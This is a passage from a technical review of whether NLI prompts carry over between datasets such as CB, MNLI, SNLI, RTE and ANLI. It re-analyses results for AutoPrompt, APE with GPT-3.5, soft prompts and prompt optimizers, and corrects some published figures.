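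Whether an edit supports or undermines the conclusion can matter as well. Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, asked small models a question, changed one premise and asked again. Qwen3-1.7B was always right the second time when the new premise supported the conclusion, and always wrong when the edit removed the support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. The test had only 30 items, and the first question stayed in the conversation, which may have made the model more likely to repeat its first answer.

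Models also often misjudge pairs that an edit has changed from entailment to neutral. *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) tested four models, including RoBERTa and LLaMA, on presuppositions in English. When a substituted word had removed the entailment, the models correctly answered neutral on only 24% to 52% of the pairs.

Scores on label-changing edits also depend on who decides whether the label has changed. For one set of edited SNLI pairs, *Truth or Twist?* (2025) found that human annotators thought every edit had changed the label, while language model judges thought so less often. The paper suggests that the inserted keywords swayed the annotators. If so, some answers scored as failures to notice an edit may be correct.

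## Moving a prompt from one inference dataset to another

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that AutoPrompt's performance depends heavily on the dataset and that its prompts "do not generalize well across datasets". The first claim is about the method, which beats fine-tuning on SICK-E but loses to it on MNLI when a researcher runs the search from scratch on each dataset. The second is about whether a particular prompt transfers, which a researcher tests by putting the trigger tokens found on CB into MNLI's sentence pairs and measuring accuracy.

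Either claim can be true without the other. In one test by Li and colleagues, a program wrote one instruction for each of two sets of common-sense questions. On the second set, the instruction written for the first scored 79.9%, while the instruction written for the second scored 75.6%. The first instruction carried over well, but the program failed to write one as good for the second set. Leidinger and colleagues cite the paper by Ishibashi and colleagues for both claims.

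### Rerunning AutoPrompt on MNLI

On the balanced three-label version of SICK-E, AutoPrompt with RoBERTa did better than head-based fine-tuning when both had few training examples. Ishibashi and colleagues found the opposite on MNLI with the same model. They suggest that differences in subject matter and annotation guidelines may explain this.

However, the fine-tuning recipe changed along with the dataset. Ishibashi and colleagues took their fine-tuning scores from an earlier study by Scao and Rush, who had followed published advice on fine-tuning with little data by using a low learning rate and at least 250 training steps. In the SICK-E experiments of Shin and colleagues, fine-tuned RoBERTa sometimes failed outright, which lowered its average. Fine-tuning may therefore have done better on MNLI partly because Scao and Rush used a better recipe. The CB scores cannot be compared, because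 Scao and Rush reported macro F1 and Ishibashi and colleagues reported accuracy, so the reversal depends on MNLI alone.

AutoPrompt's own scores are firmer evidence. It reached 69.3% on balanced SICK-E but only 37.7% on MNLI, close to the majority baseline. Part of that difference may come from the amount of training data, since each MNLI prompt had 200 examples. But Utama and colleagues got 51.1% on MNLI from a frozen RoBERTa-large with a prompt, so AutoPrompt's search failed to find words that bring out what the model can do. AutoPrompt's success on SICK-E did not recur on MNLI, but it is much less certain that the dataset explains why fine-tuning overtook it.

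### Three conditions for blaming the prompt

To show that a particular prompt fails to carry over, an experiment has to establish three things:

1. The prompt works on the dataset it came from.
2. On the new dataset, it does clearly worse than a prompt made for that dataset.
3. The cause is the prompt, and not the model's weights or the difficulty of the new dataset.

A string of random words scores at chance on every dataset, but that isn't a failure to transfer. Because some datasets are harder than others, the transferred prompt is compared with one made for the new dataset. ANLI, for example, lowers every prompt's score because its makers kept the pairs that had fooled a strong model. The comparison helps only if the method can find a prompt that beats guessing on the new dataset. Otherwise, every prompt will look equally good. If the researcher has fine-tuned the model, the weights also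 matter, because they move to the new dataset along with the prompt.

### Four moves between CB and MNLI

Ishibashi and colleagues tested the four AutoPrompt prompts and four fine-tuned models they had made for each dataset on the other dataset. The table rearranges their results. The last column is the transfer gap, which is the score of a prompt made for the new dataset minus the score of the prompt transferred from the other dataset.

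| Method | Move | Score on its own dataset | Score on the new dataset | RoD | Score of a prompt made for the new dataset | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | CB to MNLI | 68.3 | 36.1 | 0.47 | 37.7 | 1.6 |
| AutoPrompt | MNLI to CB | 37.7 | 42.9 | −0.14 | 68.3 | 25.4 |
| Hand-written, fine-tuned | CB to MNLI | 95.1 | 43.4 | 0.54 | 65.5 | 22.1 |
| Hand-written, fine-tuned | MNLI to CB | 65.5 | 43.8 | 0.33 | 95.1 | 51.3 |

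One RoD in the table differs from the published one. For AutoPrompt from MNLI to CB, Ishibashi and colleagues print 0.12. Their own definition gives

1 − 42.9/37.7 = −0.14.

The printed figure is 1 − 37.7/42.9, which has the ratio inverted. The figure should be negative, because accuracy rose by 5.2 points when these prompts were moved to CB.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that both methods lose more when moved from CB to MNLI than in the opposite direction, and that MNLI is therefore the better dataset for fine-tuning with discrete prompts. Correcting the slip widens this difference. But their RoD divides a score on one dataset by a score on another with a different baseline. A prompt that made the model answer "contradiction" every time would score 50% on CB and about a third on MNLI, giving an RoD of about 0.33 even though the prompt would be equally useless on both.

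The transfer gaps are in the opposite order. Both methods lost more moving from MNLI to CB than from CB to MNLI, in absolute terms and as a share of the score of the prompt made for the new dataset. AutoPrompt lost 4% of that score on MNLI and 37% on CB, and the fine-tuned models lost 34% and 54%.

The gaps on CB are too large to be luck, even though its test set has only 56 pairs. The gap is about 14 answers for the average AutoPrompt prompt and about 29 for the fine-tuned models. The scores also don't show that MNLI is a better source than CB. The models fine-tuned on MNLI scored 43.8% on CB, below the 50% they would have got by always answering "contradiction", while the models fine-tuned on CB scored about seven points above the baseline on MNLI.

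None of the four moves meets all three conditions.

| Method and move | Did the prompt work on its own dataset? | Was it clearly worse than a prompt made for the new one? | Was the prompt to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt, CB to MNLI | Yes, 18 points above the baseline | No, and both were close to the baseline | There is no clear loss to explain |
| AutoPrompt, MNLI to CB | No, within two points of the baseline | Yes, by 25.4 points | Possibly, since the weights were frozen |
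| Hand-written, CB to MNLI | Yes | Yes, by 22.1 points | No, the prompt was the same and the weights differed |
| Hand-written, MNLI to CB | Yes | Yes, by 51.3 points | No, the prompt was the same and the weights differed |

All four scores for the hand-written prompt use the same wording and label words. With this prompt, RoBERTa scored 95.1% on CB after training on CB and 43.8% after training on MNLI. The 51-point gap reflects how poorly the model's retrained weights transferred, so it isn't evidence against the prompt.

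Utama and colleagues' result partly supports the claim that AutoPrompt's CB prompts fail on MNLI, because their frozen model scored 51.1% there, 15 points more than the CB prompts' 36.1%. The trigger tokens may not be the only cause of the failure, though, because AutoPrompt also chooses the label words. Its CB prompts signal entailment with years such as 1930, and even sensible trigger tokens could fail on MNLI with label words like those. AutoPrompt's CB prompts probably don't work on MNLI, but this is little evidence about prompts that people would write.

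### Ten short prompts at a time

Chen and colleagues also moved prompts between NLI datasets, with RoBERTa-large frozen. They chose their ten best three-word prompts using small samples of one dataset, and the model then picked among the ten for each pair in the new dataset.

| Prompts chosen on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy of prompts chosen on the test dataset | Transfer gap | Share of the margin over guessing lost |
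|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | SNLI | 40.48 | 50.61 | 10.13 | 59% |
| MNLI | SNLI | 47.96 | 50.61 | 2.65 | 15% |
| SNLI | RTE | 54.51 | 58.70 | 4.19 | 48% |
| MNLI | RTE | 55.81 | 58.70 | 2.89 | 33% |

The fourth column adds the published fall to the published accuracy. The sum is the same for both rows of each test dataset, which confirms that the falls are transfer gaps, not drops from the source dataset's score.

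Performance fell most when prompts moved from RTE to SNLI, but this move also changed the task. RTE has two labels, for which Chen and colleagues used "Yes" and "No", while SNLI has a third, neutral, for which they used "Maybe". Because the prompts were chosen on RTE, they were not selected for making "Maybe" probable on neutral examples. Chen and colleagues attribute the large fall to the different number of classes.

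The same mismatch affects prompts moved to RTE, which has no neutral label. The model has to answer "No" to pairs that would get "Maybe" on SNLI, so a prompt that separates "Yes" from "Maybe" well may still do badly on RTE.

Only the move from MNLI to SNLI keeps the same three labels and label words, and it has the smallest gap, 2.65 points. SNLI's test set has 10,000 pairs, so the sampling error of one score is only about half a point. The RTE gaps of 4.19 and 2.89 points are less certain because that test set has 277 pairs. They amount to about 12 and eight answers, and the standard error of a single accuracy there is three points. The model could also barely do RTE, since even the prompts chosen on it scored only six points above always answering "Yes".

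Chen and colleagues conclude that their prompts can be transferable and that MNLI is a robust source. MNLI was the better source for both targets, but they did not move any prompts to MNLI, where AutoPrompt's CB prompts only matched the baseline. They also chose among ten prompts for each pair, which may hide failures of individual prompts that would affect a user with only one.

For comparison, they moved sentiment prompts between SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and Yelp's business reviews. The gaps were 1.58 and 5.37 points, compared with margins of about 40 points over guessing. Both datasets have two labels and use the same label words.

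### The same wordings on RTE and CB

Leidinger and colleagues used one set of NLI prompts on both RTE and CB, so their results can show whether a wording that suits one dataset suits the other. They say that prompts transfer poorly between datasets, but their examples come from sentiment analysis. The best prompt for the smaller OPT-IML model on IMDB, a set of film reviews, was "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie." It scored 97.6% on IMDB and barely above chance on SST-2. This case meets all three conditions, because the prompt worked on IMDB, the model's weights did not change, and most of the other kinds of prompt averaged over 90% on SST-2.

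The published averages for RTE and CB allow a rough test of whether the same kinds of prompt do best on both datasets. The prompts fall into six groups: statements, questions and orders; active and passive; past, present and future; seven modal verbs; "claim" and "assertion"; "entailment" and "implication". For each of the five models, the best kind of prompt in each group on RTE can be compared with the best kind on CB, which gives 30 comparisons.

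| Result | Comparisons (of 30) |
|---|---|
| The same kind of prompt was best on both datasets | 15 |
| The best kinds on CB were tied and included the best on RTE | 2 |
| Different kinds of prompt were best | 13 |

If the best kinds had been picked at random, about 11 or 12 of the 30 would have matched. The best kinds on one dataset are therefore a poor guide to the best on the other, as Leidinger and colleagues say.

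Choosing the wrong kind of wording usually made little difference, however. In 29 of the 30 comparisons, RTE's best kind scored at most 2.6 points below CB's own best kind on CB. The exception was LLaMA 30B, where "entailment" was 0.6 points better than "implication" on RTE but 12 points worse on CB. Using CB's best kind on RTE never lowered the score by more than 2.1 points.

Most of these models scored too low for a meaningful test of whether prompts transfer, since a model that scores 52% on RTE under every wording has no good prompt to transfer. Only the larger OPT-IML model scored well above the baseline on both datasets. For that model, the same kind of prompt was best on both datasets in five of the six groups. In the sixth, modal verbs, "might" was best on RTE but scored 2.6 points lower than "would" on CB.

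These are averages over several prompts of each kind. Individual prompts vary more, so performance could drop more than the averages suggest if the best prompt on RTE is used on CB.

### Instructions written for GPT-3.5

Li and colleagues ran the most direct test, and its result contradicts Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion. They used APE, which has a language model write plain-English instructions from examples, with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They gave APE 16 labelled examples from one NLI dataset at a time and tested the best instruction on that dataset and on a related one. Each test set had 1,000 pairs, except RTE's, which had 277. The prompts contained no solved examples, and the scores are averages over five runs with different training samples.

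Li and colleagues ran the same test on other tasks, and the table includes some of those results. DROP contains questions about passages, which they split by whether the answer is a number or a piece of text. The DROP scores are F1, and the others are accuracy.

| Tested on | Instruction made for that dataset | Instruction made for another dataset | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 73.4 | 73.3 (from ANLI) | 0.1 |
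| ANLI | 46.0 | 45.4 (from MNLI) | 0.6 |
| RTE | 78.3 | 79.0 (from HANS) | −0.7 |
| HANS | 68.4 | 67.2 (from RTE) | 1.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.7 | 69.1 (from Flipkart product reviews) | 10.6 |
| Flipkart product reviews | 85.1 | 78.4 (from Yelp) | 6.7 |
| OpenbookQA, science questions | 80.1 | 69.2 (from PIQA, everyday physics) | 10.9 |
| DROP, text answers | 63.1 | 20.1 (from DROP, number answers) | 43.0 |

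The four NLI gaps are all about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. The instructions worked on their own datasets, scoring 13 points above guessing on ANLI and more on the others, and the weights never changed. The experiment could therefore have detected a sizeable loss on NLI, but it found none. The same method did find failures on the other tasks, though those results are noisier. The sentiment and common-sense test sets had only 150 items, and the instructions made from IMDB reviews had a standard deviation of 13.4 points on Flipkart.

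These scores also show that RoD misleads here because ANLI is harder than MNLI. The instruction made for MNLI scored 73.4% on MNLI and 45.4% on ANLI, an RoD of 0.38. By this measure, which comes from Ishibashi and colleagues, the loss is worse than that of their fine-tuned models from MNLI to CB. But even an instruction made for ANLI scored only 46.0% on ANLI. Moving that instruction to MNLI gives an RoD of −0.59, as if the move had greatly improved the instruction.

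The result may not hold for larger searches or less similar datasets. APE had only four candidate instructions to choose from in each run, whereas AutoPrompt can put any of 50,000 tokens in each position. With only four sensible descriptions of the task to choose from, APE had little room to fit an instruction to the quirks of one dataset. Li and colleagues also paired closely related datasets. MNLI and ANLI share the same three labels, and RTE and HANS share the same two. They did not test CB, whose labels describe a speaker's commitment, so nobody has shown that an instruction made for MNLI would do as well on CB as one made for CB. AutoPrompt's gap on that move was 25 points.

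These studies support a weaker claim than Ishibashi and colleagues make. Fluent English prompts seem to carry over well between NLI datasets with the same labels, and less well when the labels change. Token strings found by search may carry over much worse, but the only direct evidence for that comes from prompts that either failed on their own dataset or lacked a good comparison on the new one.

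### Tests on current models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' comparison on a current model, with several prompts, several NLI datasets and frozen weights. Recent studies typically vary the prompt or the dataset, but not both.

Most of these studies use one prompt throughout. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) applies a single template to MNLI, ANLI and newly written items, asking for a one-word answer on whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or neither. It uses a separate yes/no question for RTE. Aluguvelly likewise gave GPT-4o-mini a single instruction for all the evaluation sets. Measuring a transfer gap would require a second prompt for comparison. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tests instruction-tuned models on traditional NLI tasks with simple prompts, on the belief that simplicity keeps the model focused on the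 task.

*Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025) uses the opposite design, testing GPT-4o and several Llama 3.1 models on a single dataset with nine prompts adapted from the templates of a large collection of instruction-training data. Sadrieh's experiments come closer to testing whether the best wording on one dataset is also the best on another. They use nine to 15 wordings each for ANLI, RTE and CB, but measure only how much the wordings differ within each dataset.

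*TraceLLM* (2026) compares a transferred prompt with one optimized on the target dataset, though for a different task. The task is requirements traceability, which means finding which documents in a software project belong together, such as a use case and the test case that checks it. On the EasyClinic dataset, a prompt optimized on a NASA dataset had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.93, while a prompt optimized on EasyClinic itself had 0.60 and 0.92. Both had an F2 score of 0.83, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. This was a preliminary experiment on one pair of datasets, but it agrees with the NLI results for GPT-3.5.

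In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuned models much more fully. They trained the open model families OPT and OLMo2 on up to 128 examples of MNLI or SNLI, using a fixed pattern for the input, and tested them on the other dataset and six more. As in the hand-written half of Ishibashi and colleagues' experiment, only the weights differ between the models. The table gives accuracy for the largest model of each family, averaged over three runs. Guessing would score 50% on every dataset. SciTail consists of science questions, WNLI tests what a pronoun refers to, and PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share many words but may not be paraphrases.

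| Tested on | OPT 30B, trained on MNLI | OPT 30B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on MNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 89.0 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 84.1 |
| SNLI | 86.8 | 96.1 | 81.8 | 98.0 |
| SciTail | 74.7 | 76.8 | 53.7 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 71.2 | 70.7 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 59.3 | 58.8 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 53.0 | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 50.7 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 73.9 |
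| PAWS | 48.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 | 69.6 |

The transfer gaps between MNLI and SNLI are 3.0 and 3.3 points on MNLI, and 9.3 and 16.2 on SNLI. Even the largest is below the 22 and 51 points that RoBERTa's weights lost between MNLI and CB. The 16.2-point gap is uncertain because OLMo2's SNLI score after training on MNLI had a standard deviation of 24.8 points across the three runs.

On the six datasets that neither version of a model had trained on, the choice of training data changed OPT 30B's score by at most 2.1 points, while the choice of test dataset changed it by up to 27. OLMo2 was more sensitive to its training data, by up to seven points on SciTail. A low score on a new dataset is therefore weak evidence against what the model learned from the old one, because the new dataset may be hard for that model whatever it was trained on.

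Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a model that carries over well to one dataset also carries over well to others. Models that do better on their training dataset tend to do better everywhere, so a simple correlation would mostly reflect overall quality. To remove this, they measured accuracy at many points during each training run. For each outside dataset d, they fitted a curve f that predicts accuracy on d from accuracy on the training dataset, and took the difference at each point t:

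e(d, t) = accuracy on d at t − f(accuracy on the training dataset at t).

A positive e means that the model did better on d than its general progress predicts. They then correlated these differences for every pair of outside datasets and found no consistent pattern. Two datasets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training dataset made the correlations stronger. Each model did badly on at least one dataset. Their experiments involved trained weights, and prompts may behave more regularly, but a single pair of datasets, such as CB and MNLI, is not enough to show how well anything carries over in NLI.

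## Why prompts fail to carry over, and what reduces the loss

Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that differences in subject matter and annotation guidelines made AutoPrompt's accuracy uneven, but they did not test this. Other possible causes are differences in label proportions, clues that annotators left in the hypotheses, label words that suit only one dataset, and a prompt search that used too few examples. Each cause would produce a different pattern of losses.

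### Labels that mean different things

The same two sentences can deserve different labels in different datasets. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two. A labeller who always assumed a single event would have to treat a sentence about having a sandwich for lunch as contradicting one about a Supreme Court appointment. A labeller who never assumed a single event would find contradictions only between broad statements.

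SNLI largely avoids the problem because both sentences in a pair describe the same photo, and MNLI's writers had nearly the same instructions. SICK and CB follow other conventions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, read a small sample of the errors that models trained on SNLI and MNLI made on SICK. They concluded that SICK has a narrower idea of contradiction, closer to the one used in logic. CB's idea of contradiction is wide in a different sense, since a pair can count as a contradiction when the speaker only leans towards thinking a clause is false. The first two pairs in the table are shortened, and the third is invented.

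| Premise | Hypothesis | One convention | Another convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat sank in the Pacific | A boat sank in the Atlantic | Contradiction, if there was one sinking | Neutral, if there may have been two |
| A cowboy rides a horse around a barrel | A cowgirl rides a horse around a barrel | Neutral in SICK | Contradiction, according to BERT trained on MNLI |
| I don't think the shop is open | The shop is open | Contradiction in CB, if annotators rate the speaker's commitment between −3 and −1 | Neutral under SNLI's instructions, since the hypothesis is not definitely false |

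SICK's labels do not follow its convention consistently. The dataset labels a sentence about a blond child going down a slide and one about a dark-haired child going down a slide as a contradiction, although there could be two children, just as there could be two riders.

CB's labels also depend on how researchers convert the ratings. Suppose ten annotators rate a clause, and seven choose 0, two choose 1 and one chooses 2. Jiang and de Marneffe would discard the pair because fewer than 80% of the ratings are 0. *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021) also accepts a pair as neutral if the variance of the ratings is at most 1 and their mean is within 0.5 of zero. Here the variance is 0.44 and the mean is 0.4, so it would keep the pair as neutral.

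If differences in label meaning explain the losses, a model should carry over well between SNLI and MNLI but badly to SICK, and on SICK it should label neutral pairs as contradictions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's accuracies for BERT fit the first prediction.

| Training data | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MNLI | Tested on SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |
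| Both | 90.6 | | 59.1 |

Always answering "neutral" would also score 56.9% on the paper's 9,840 SICK pairs, so training on half a million SNLI pairs gave BERT no advantage there. The errors fit this explanation less well. Of the nine BERT errors on SICK that the paper prints with a label, four are neutral pairs that BERT labeled as contradictions, but two are contradictions that it labeled as neutral.

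SNLI and MNLI define their labels almost identically, so definitions can't explain the transfer gaps of 10.0 points on SNLI and 8.5 on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that training on several genres helps, because accuracy fell less when models trained on MNLI were tested on SNLI than in the other direction. But they measured the fall from the score on the source dataset, and SNLI is the easier dataset. Measured by transfer gap, all six of their models lost more on SNLI. Their results also come from trained weights, which absorb a dataset's conventions far more thoroughly than a ten-token prompt can.

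### Label proportions and shared vocabulary

Label imbalance in CB cannot be the main reason that prompts found on it do poorly on MNLI. A search on unbalanced data can favour prompts that predict the common labels, and CB has so few neutral pairs that a prompt that never predicts neutral would lose little accuracy. That prompt would get every neutral pair in MNLI wrong, but it could still score about 67% there, whereas AutoPrompt's CB prompts scored 36.1%.

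Li and colleagues tested whether label proportions explain the losses of the instructions that GPT-3.5 wrote. They measured the difference between a source dataset s and a target dataset t with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_s(y) × log(P_s(y) / P_t(y)), summed over all labels y.

D is 0 when the proportions match and grows as they diverge. Their second measure, input similarity, was the rank correlation between the counts of each word or word sequence in samples of the two datasets.

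On the four sets of customer and film reviews, both measures ranked the best source first for every target, with one tie for label proportions. Similarity also ranked the other two sources correctly for all four targets, while label proportions ranked them incorrectly for three. Some of this agreement may be luck, since each test set had only 150 reviews.

Both measures were less reliable on common-sense questions. Label proportions pointed to the worse source for two of the three targets. The labels in these datasets are option letters, so their proportions carry little information about the questions. Input similarity pointed to the worse source for OpenbookQA, although Li and colleagues write that it matched the best source for every target. PIQA's inputs are more similar to OpenbookQA's than SocialIQA's are (0.69 against 0.62), but SocialIQA's instruction scored two points higher on OpenbookQA.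 Li and colleagues call the question unresolved, and they did not report either measure for the NLI datasets.

A simpler explanation is that the instructions described the wrong task. The best instruction for Flipkart described the output as a "binary classification" into positive and negative, although the reviews could also be neutral. Yelp also has a neutral label, which would explain why Flipkart's instructions did badly there. The best instruction for DROP's numerical questions required a numerical value, which rules out nearly every correct answer to the questions with text answers.

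### Clues in the hypotheses

People who write hypotheses for a given label can leave clues to that label in the wording. "The man is sleeping", a contradiction in SNLI, would contradict almost any caption that describes a man doing something, so a model can often guess its label without the premise. Bowman and colleagues had to warn their writers against reusing one sentence for many captions. Such clues explain how RoBERTa, in the experiment by Kavumba and colleagues, could solve most SNLI pairs without the premises.

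Clues help on another dataset only if its annotators left the same ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suspect that SNLI and MNLI contain different clues, which would explain gaps that definitions do not, but they did not test this. If they are right, methods that learn more from the data should lose more on a new dataset. That fits the results of Utama and colleagues on HANS, where RoBERTa did worse after fine-tuning on MNLI than with frozen weights. It also fits the GPT-3.5 instructions, since 16 examples are too few to reveal many clues.

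AutoPrompt falls somewhere in between. With BERT, it chose "nobody" and "nor" as words for contradiction on SICK-E. Many SICK contradictions contain an explicit negation, such as "There is no one typing" paired with "Someone is typing on a keyboard". Three of the six SICK contradictions that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis print are of this kind. Negative words may therefore suit SICK's contradictions better than MNLI's, which often just change a detail such as a street name. This could partly explain why AutoPrompt succeeded on SICK-E and failed on MNLI, though nobody has tested it.

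### Label words and small samples

The label words that AutoPrompt found on CB look even less portable. They included years for entailment, and "Username", "boolean" and the fragment "ctory" for neutral. AutoPrompt had few examples from which to choose the neutral words. If neutral pairs are as rare in CB's training set as in its validation set, a sample of 200 contains about 18 of them. Badly chosen neutral words affect one answer in eleven on CB, but one in three on MNLI.

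Keeping the CB trigger tokens but replacing the label words with "yes", "no" and "maybe" could show how much this matters, but Ishibashi and colleagues did not run that experiment. The evidence in favour is indirect. The three-word prompts of Chen and colleagues, which used those words on both datasets, lost little when moved from MNLI to SNLI.

A small sample also makes it harder to tell a good prompt from one that scored well by chance. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes this as a central difficulty of prompt search, because a prompt's score on a few training examples is an unreliable guide to its score on new data. Ishibashi and colleagues tried 18 settings of AutoPrompt for each sample size, varying the number of trigger tokens, label words and candidates. On CB they held out only 50 pairs for development, so one answer changed a setting's score by two percentage points.

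Longer, readable prompts can overfit too. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, studied optimizers that have a language model criticize and rewrite an instruction. Such an optimizer may add a rule like "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits" after a single mistake in a counting task. The rule fixes one example and is useless for most others. Fu and colleagues describe the waste as

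inefficiency = number of tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules),

where a rule's scope is how relevant it is, on average, to the inputs, from 0 to 1. They never calculate this quantity, because nobody can measure scope directly, but it guides their remedy.

Prompts were optimized on logic puzzles and object-tracking problems with three objects and on school mathematics, then tested on versions with five or seven objects and on other mathematics datasets. Across four test models and six datasets, the optimizer TextGrad did worse than a fixed prompt for step-by-step reasoning in 14 of 24 comparisons. The test models were different from the model used during the search, so some of the loss may come from changing models.

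Work on soft prompts shows that RoBERTa itself does not prevent prompts from carrying over. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained soft prompts for the frozen RoBERTa-large, the same model that Ishibashi and colleagues used. The prompts scored 87.3% on MNLI and 91.9% on SNLI. They generally worked well when moved between tasks of the same type, such as the NLI tasks MNLI, SNLI and QNLI, and generally failed when moved between types, such as from sentiment to NLI. The best predictor of success was how much two prompts activated the same units inside the model, ahead of the distance between their vectors.

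A prompt for a frozen RoBERTa can therefore capture something that MNLI and SNLI share. AutoPrompt's MNLI prompts captured almost nothing, even on MNLI. The difference could come from the 200 examples, the restriction to real tokens or the label words. Su and colleagues did not use CB.

### Why GPT-3.5 showed no gap on inference

The absence of an NLI gap owes more to the choice of datasets than to the strong generalization of large language models, which is the explanation Li and colleagues give. The two datasets in each NLI pair had the same labels, so an instruction that named them correctly for one also did so for the other. The problem seen on the review data, an instruction with a label missing, was therefore unlikely to arise. Strong generalization cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model lost up to 43 points on their other tasks.

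GPT-3.5's training data may also have included these datasets. MNLI, RTE, HANS and ANLI were all public years before the model's March 2023 version, and OpenAI has not published the training data. Pecher and colleagues similarly suspect that exposure to the test sets of other benchmarks may have inflated the scores of instruction-trained models.

Exposure could work in two ways. The model might have memorized the answers, but then it would score well under any instruction and there would be no gap. Its 46.0% on ANLI makes that unlikely. Or it might have practised the task so often that a premise, a hypothesis and the three label names were enough to make it do NLI. Any reasonable instruction would then work equally well. This is harder to rule out, and it resembles what Webson and Pavlick saw in T0++, which did NLI even when the template asked about grammar.

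The results of Leidinger and colleagues suggest that prompts can carry over between NLI datasets without instruction training on NLI. OPT-IML's instruction training included no NLI datasets, yet the same kinds of wording mostly worked best on both RTE and CB for the larger version. The web text used in its earlier training could have contained copies of the datasets, but these results are the best available evidence that instruction training on other tasks is enough.

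### Which edits help on which benchmark

Optimizers now make hundreds of small changes to an instruction, and some changes that help on one benchmark do harm on another. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tried to find out which. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from runs of DSPy with the optimizer MIPROv2, and 17,708 more from TextGrad and GEPA. The runs covered five models, including GPT-5.2, and 11 benchmarks of common-sense, mathematical, logical, sequential and multi-step reasoning. None was an NLI benchmark. For each pair they recorded the gain:

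gain = accuracy of the new prompt − accuracy of the old prompt.

GPT-4o rated every prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity, irrelevant information and requests for the model to monitor its own reasoning. Gong and Wen then compared the average gain from edits that raised a feature's rating with the average gain from edits that did not.

A plain comparison would be unfair, because optimizers choose edits according to the state of the old prompt. Short prompts, for example, may attract more additions and also have more to gain. Gong and Wen therefore estimated e, the probability that an edit raises the feature given the old prompt's length, accuracy, model, dataset and so on. An edit that did raise it gets the weight

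w = (overall share of edits that raise the feature) / e.

If 30% of all edits raise a feature, an edit that raised it counts half when 60% of edits from the same starting point would be expected to raise it, and double when only 15% would. Edits that did not raise the feature get the corresponding weight.

A separate analysis searched the inserted text for typical phrases. Across the two analyses, four associations survived a correction for the number of comparisons.

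| Edit | Type of task | Difference in gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential | −6.0 |
| More requests to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 |
| Orders such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematical | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logical | −8.3 |

The second and fourth make sense, since working through steps helps on these tasks and a request for brevity may cut the steps short. The first is less secure. Gong and Wen use word count to check the rating for irrelevant information and report that the two agree, but the two give opposite results for sequential tasks, where longer prompts gain 9.7 points more. They also acknowledge that the results for that group come from a single dataset, although their conclusion states that every finding involves at least two.

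The mathematical result comes mostly from one benchmark, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on GSM8K. Accuracy on the mathematical tasks started at 97% on average, so edits could raise it only slightly but could lower it a lot. Gong and Wen found only a weak link between room for improvement and gain. But the type of task explained only another 0.3% of the variation in gains, so nearly all of it remains unexplained.

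The evidence is also limited because the data are observational. Optimizers tend to add warnings after a prompt has failed, so "make sure to" may be a sign that a run was already going badly, not the cause of the loss. Most edits also change several features at once. Gong and Wen acknowledge both problems and present their results as associations. Inserting the same sentence into randomly chosen prompts and measuring the change would test whether the sentence causes the loss.

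### Labelling the new data by vote

Li and colleagues' remedy assumes a researcher with labelled examples from one dataset and only unlabelled inputs from the other. It has three steps:

1. A language model writes several instructions, each from a different batch of the labelled examples.
2. Every instruction labels the new inputs. The commonest answer becomes the label, and the method discards inputs on which too few instructions agree. For reviews and common-sense questions, five of the six had to match.
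3. APE searches for an instruction on the original examples and the newly labelled ones together, in equal numbers.

The table compares this method with plain APE, with a version of APE that is only given the unlabelled inputs, and with APE run on correctly labelled data from the target. SocialIQA contains questions about social situations.

| Source and target | APE on the source | APE with unlabelled inputs | Voting method | APE on the labelled target |
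|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp to Flipkart | 78.4 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 85.1 |
| SocialIQA to OpenbookQA | 71.2 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| DROP, number to text answers | 20.1 | 16.1 | 27.7 | 63.1 |

The method beat plain APE on every target and lowered scores on the source datasets by less than a point. On the first two targets, nearly all of the gain came from showing the model some unlabelled inputs. Requiring agreement raised the accuracy of the new labels on Flipkart from 81.9% to 94.2% but changed the final score little.

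On DROP, only 3.7% of the labels were right. All the voters had learned to answer with numbers, so they agreed on wrong answers. The 7.6-point gain on DROP is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. A simple hand-written instruction scored 37.1.

Li and colleagues did not try the method on NLI, where their instructions showed no gap. It could fail on a transfer such as CB to MNLI, as it did on DROP. Voting removes errors that the instructions cause independently, but if they all lead the model to label a mild leaning as a contradiction, voting will keep that error.

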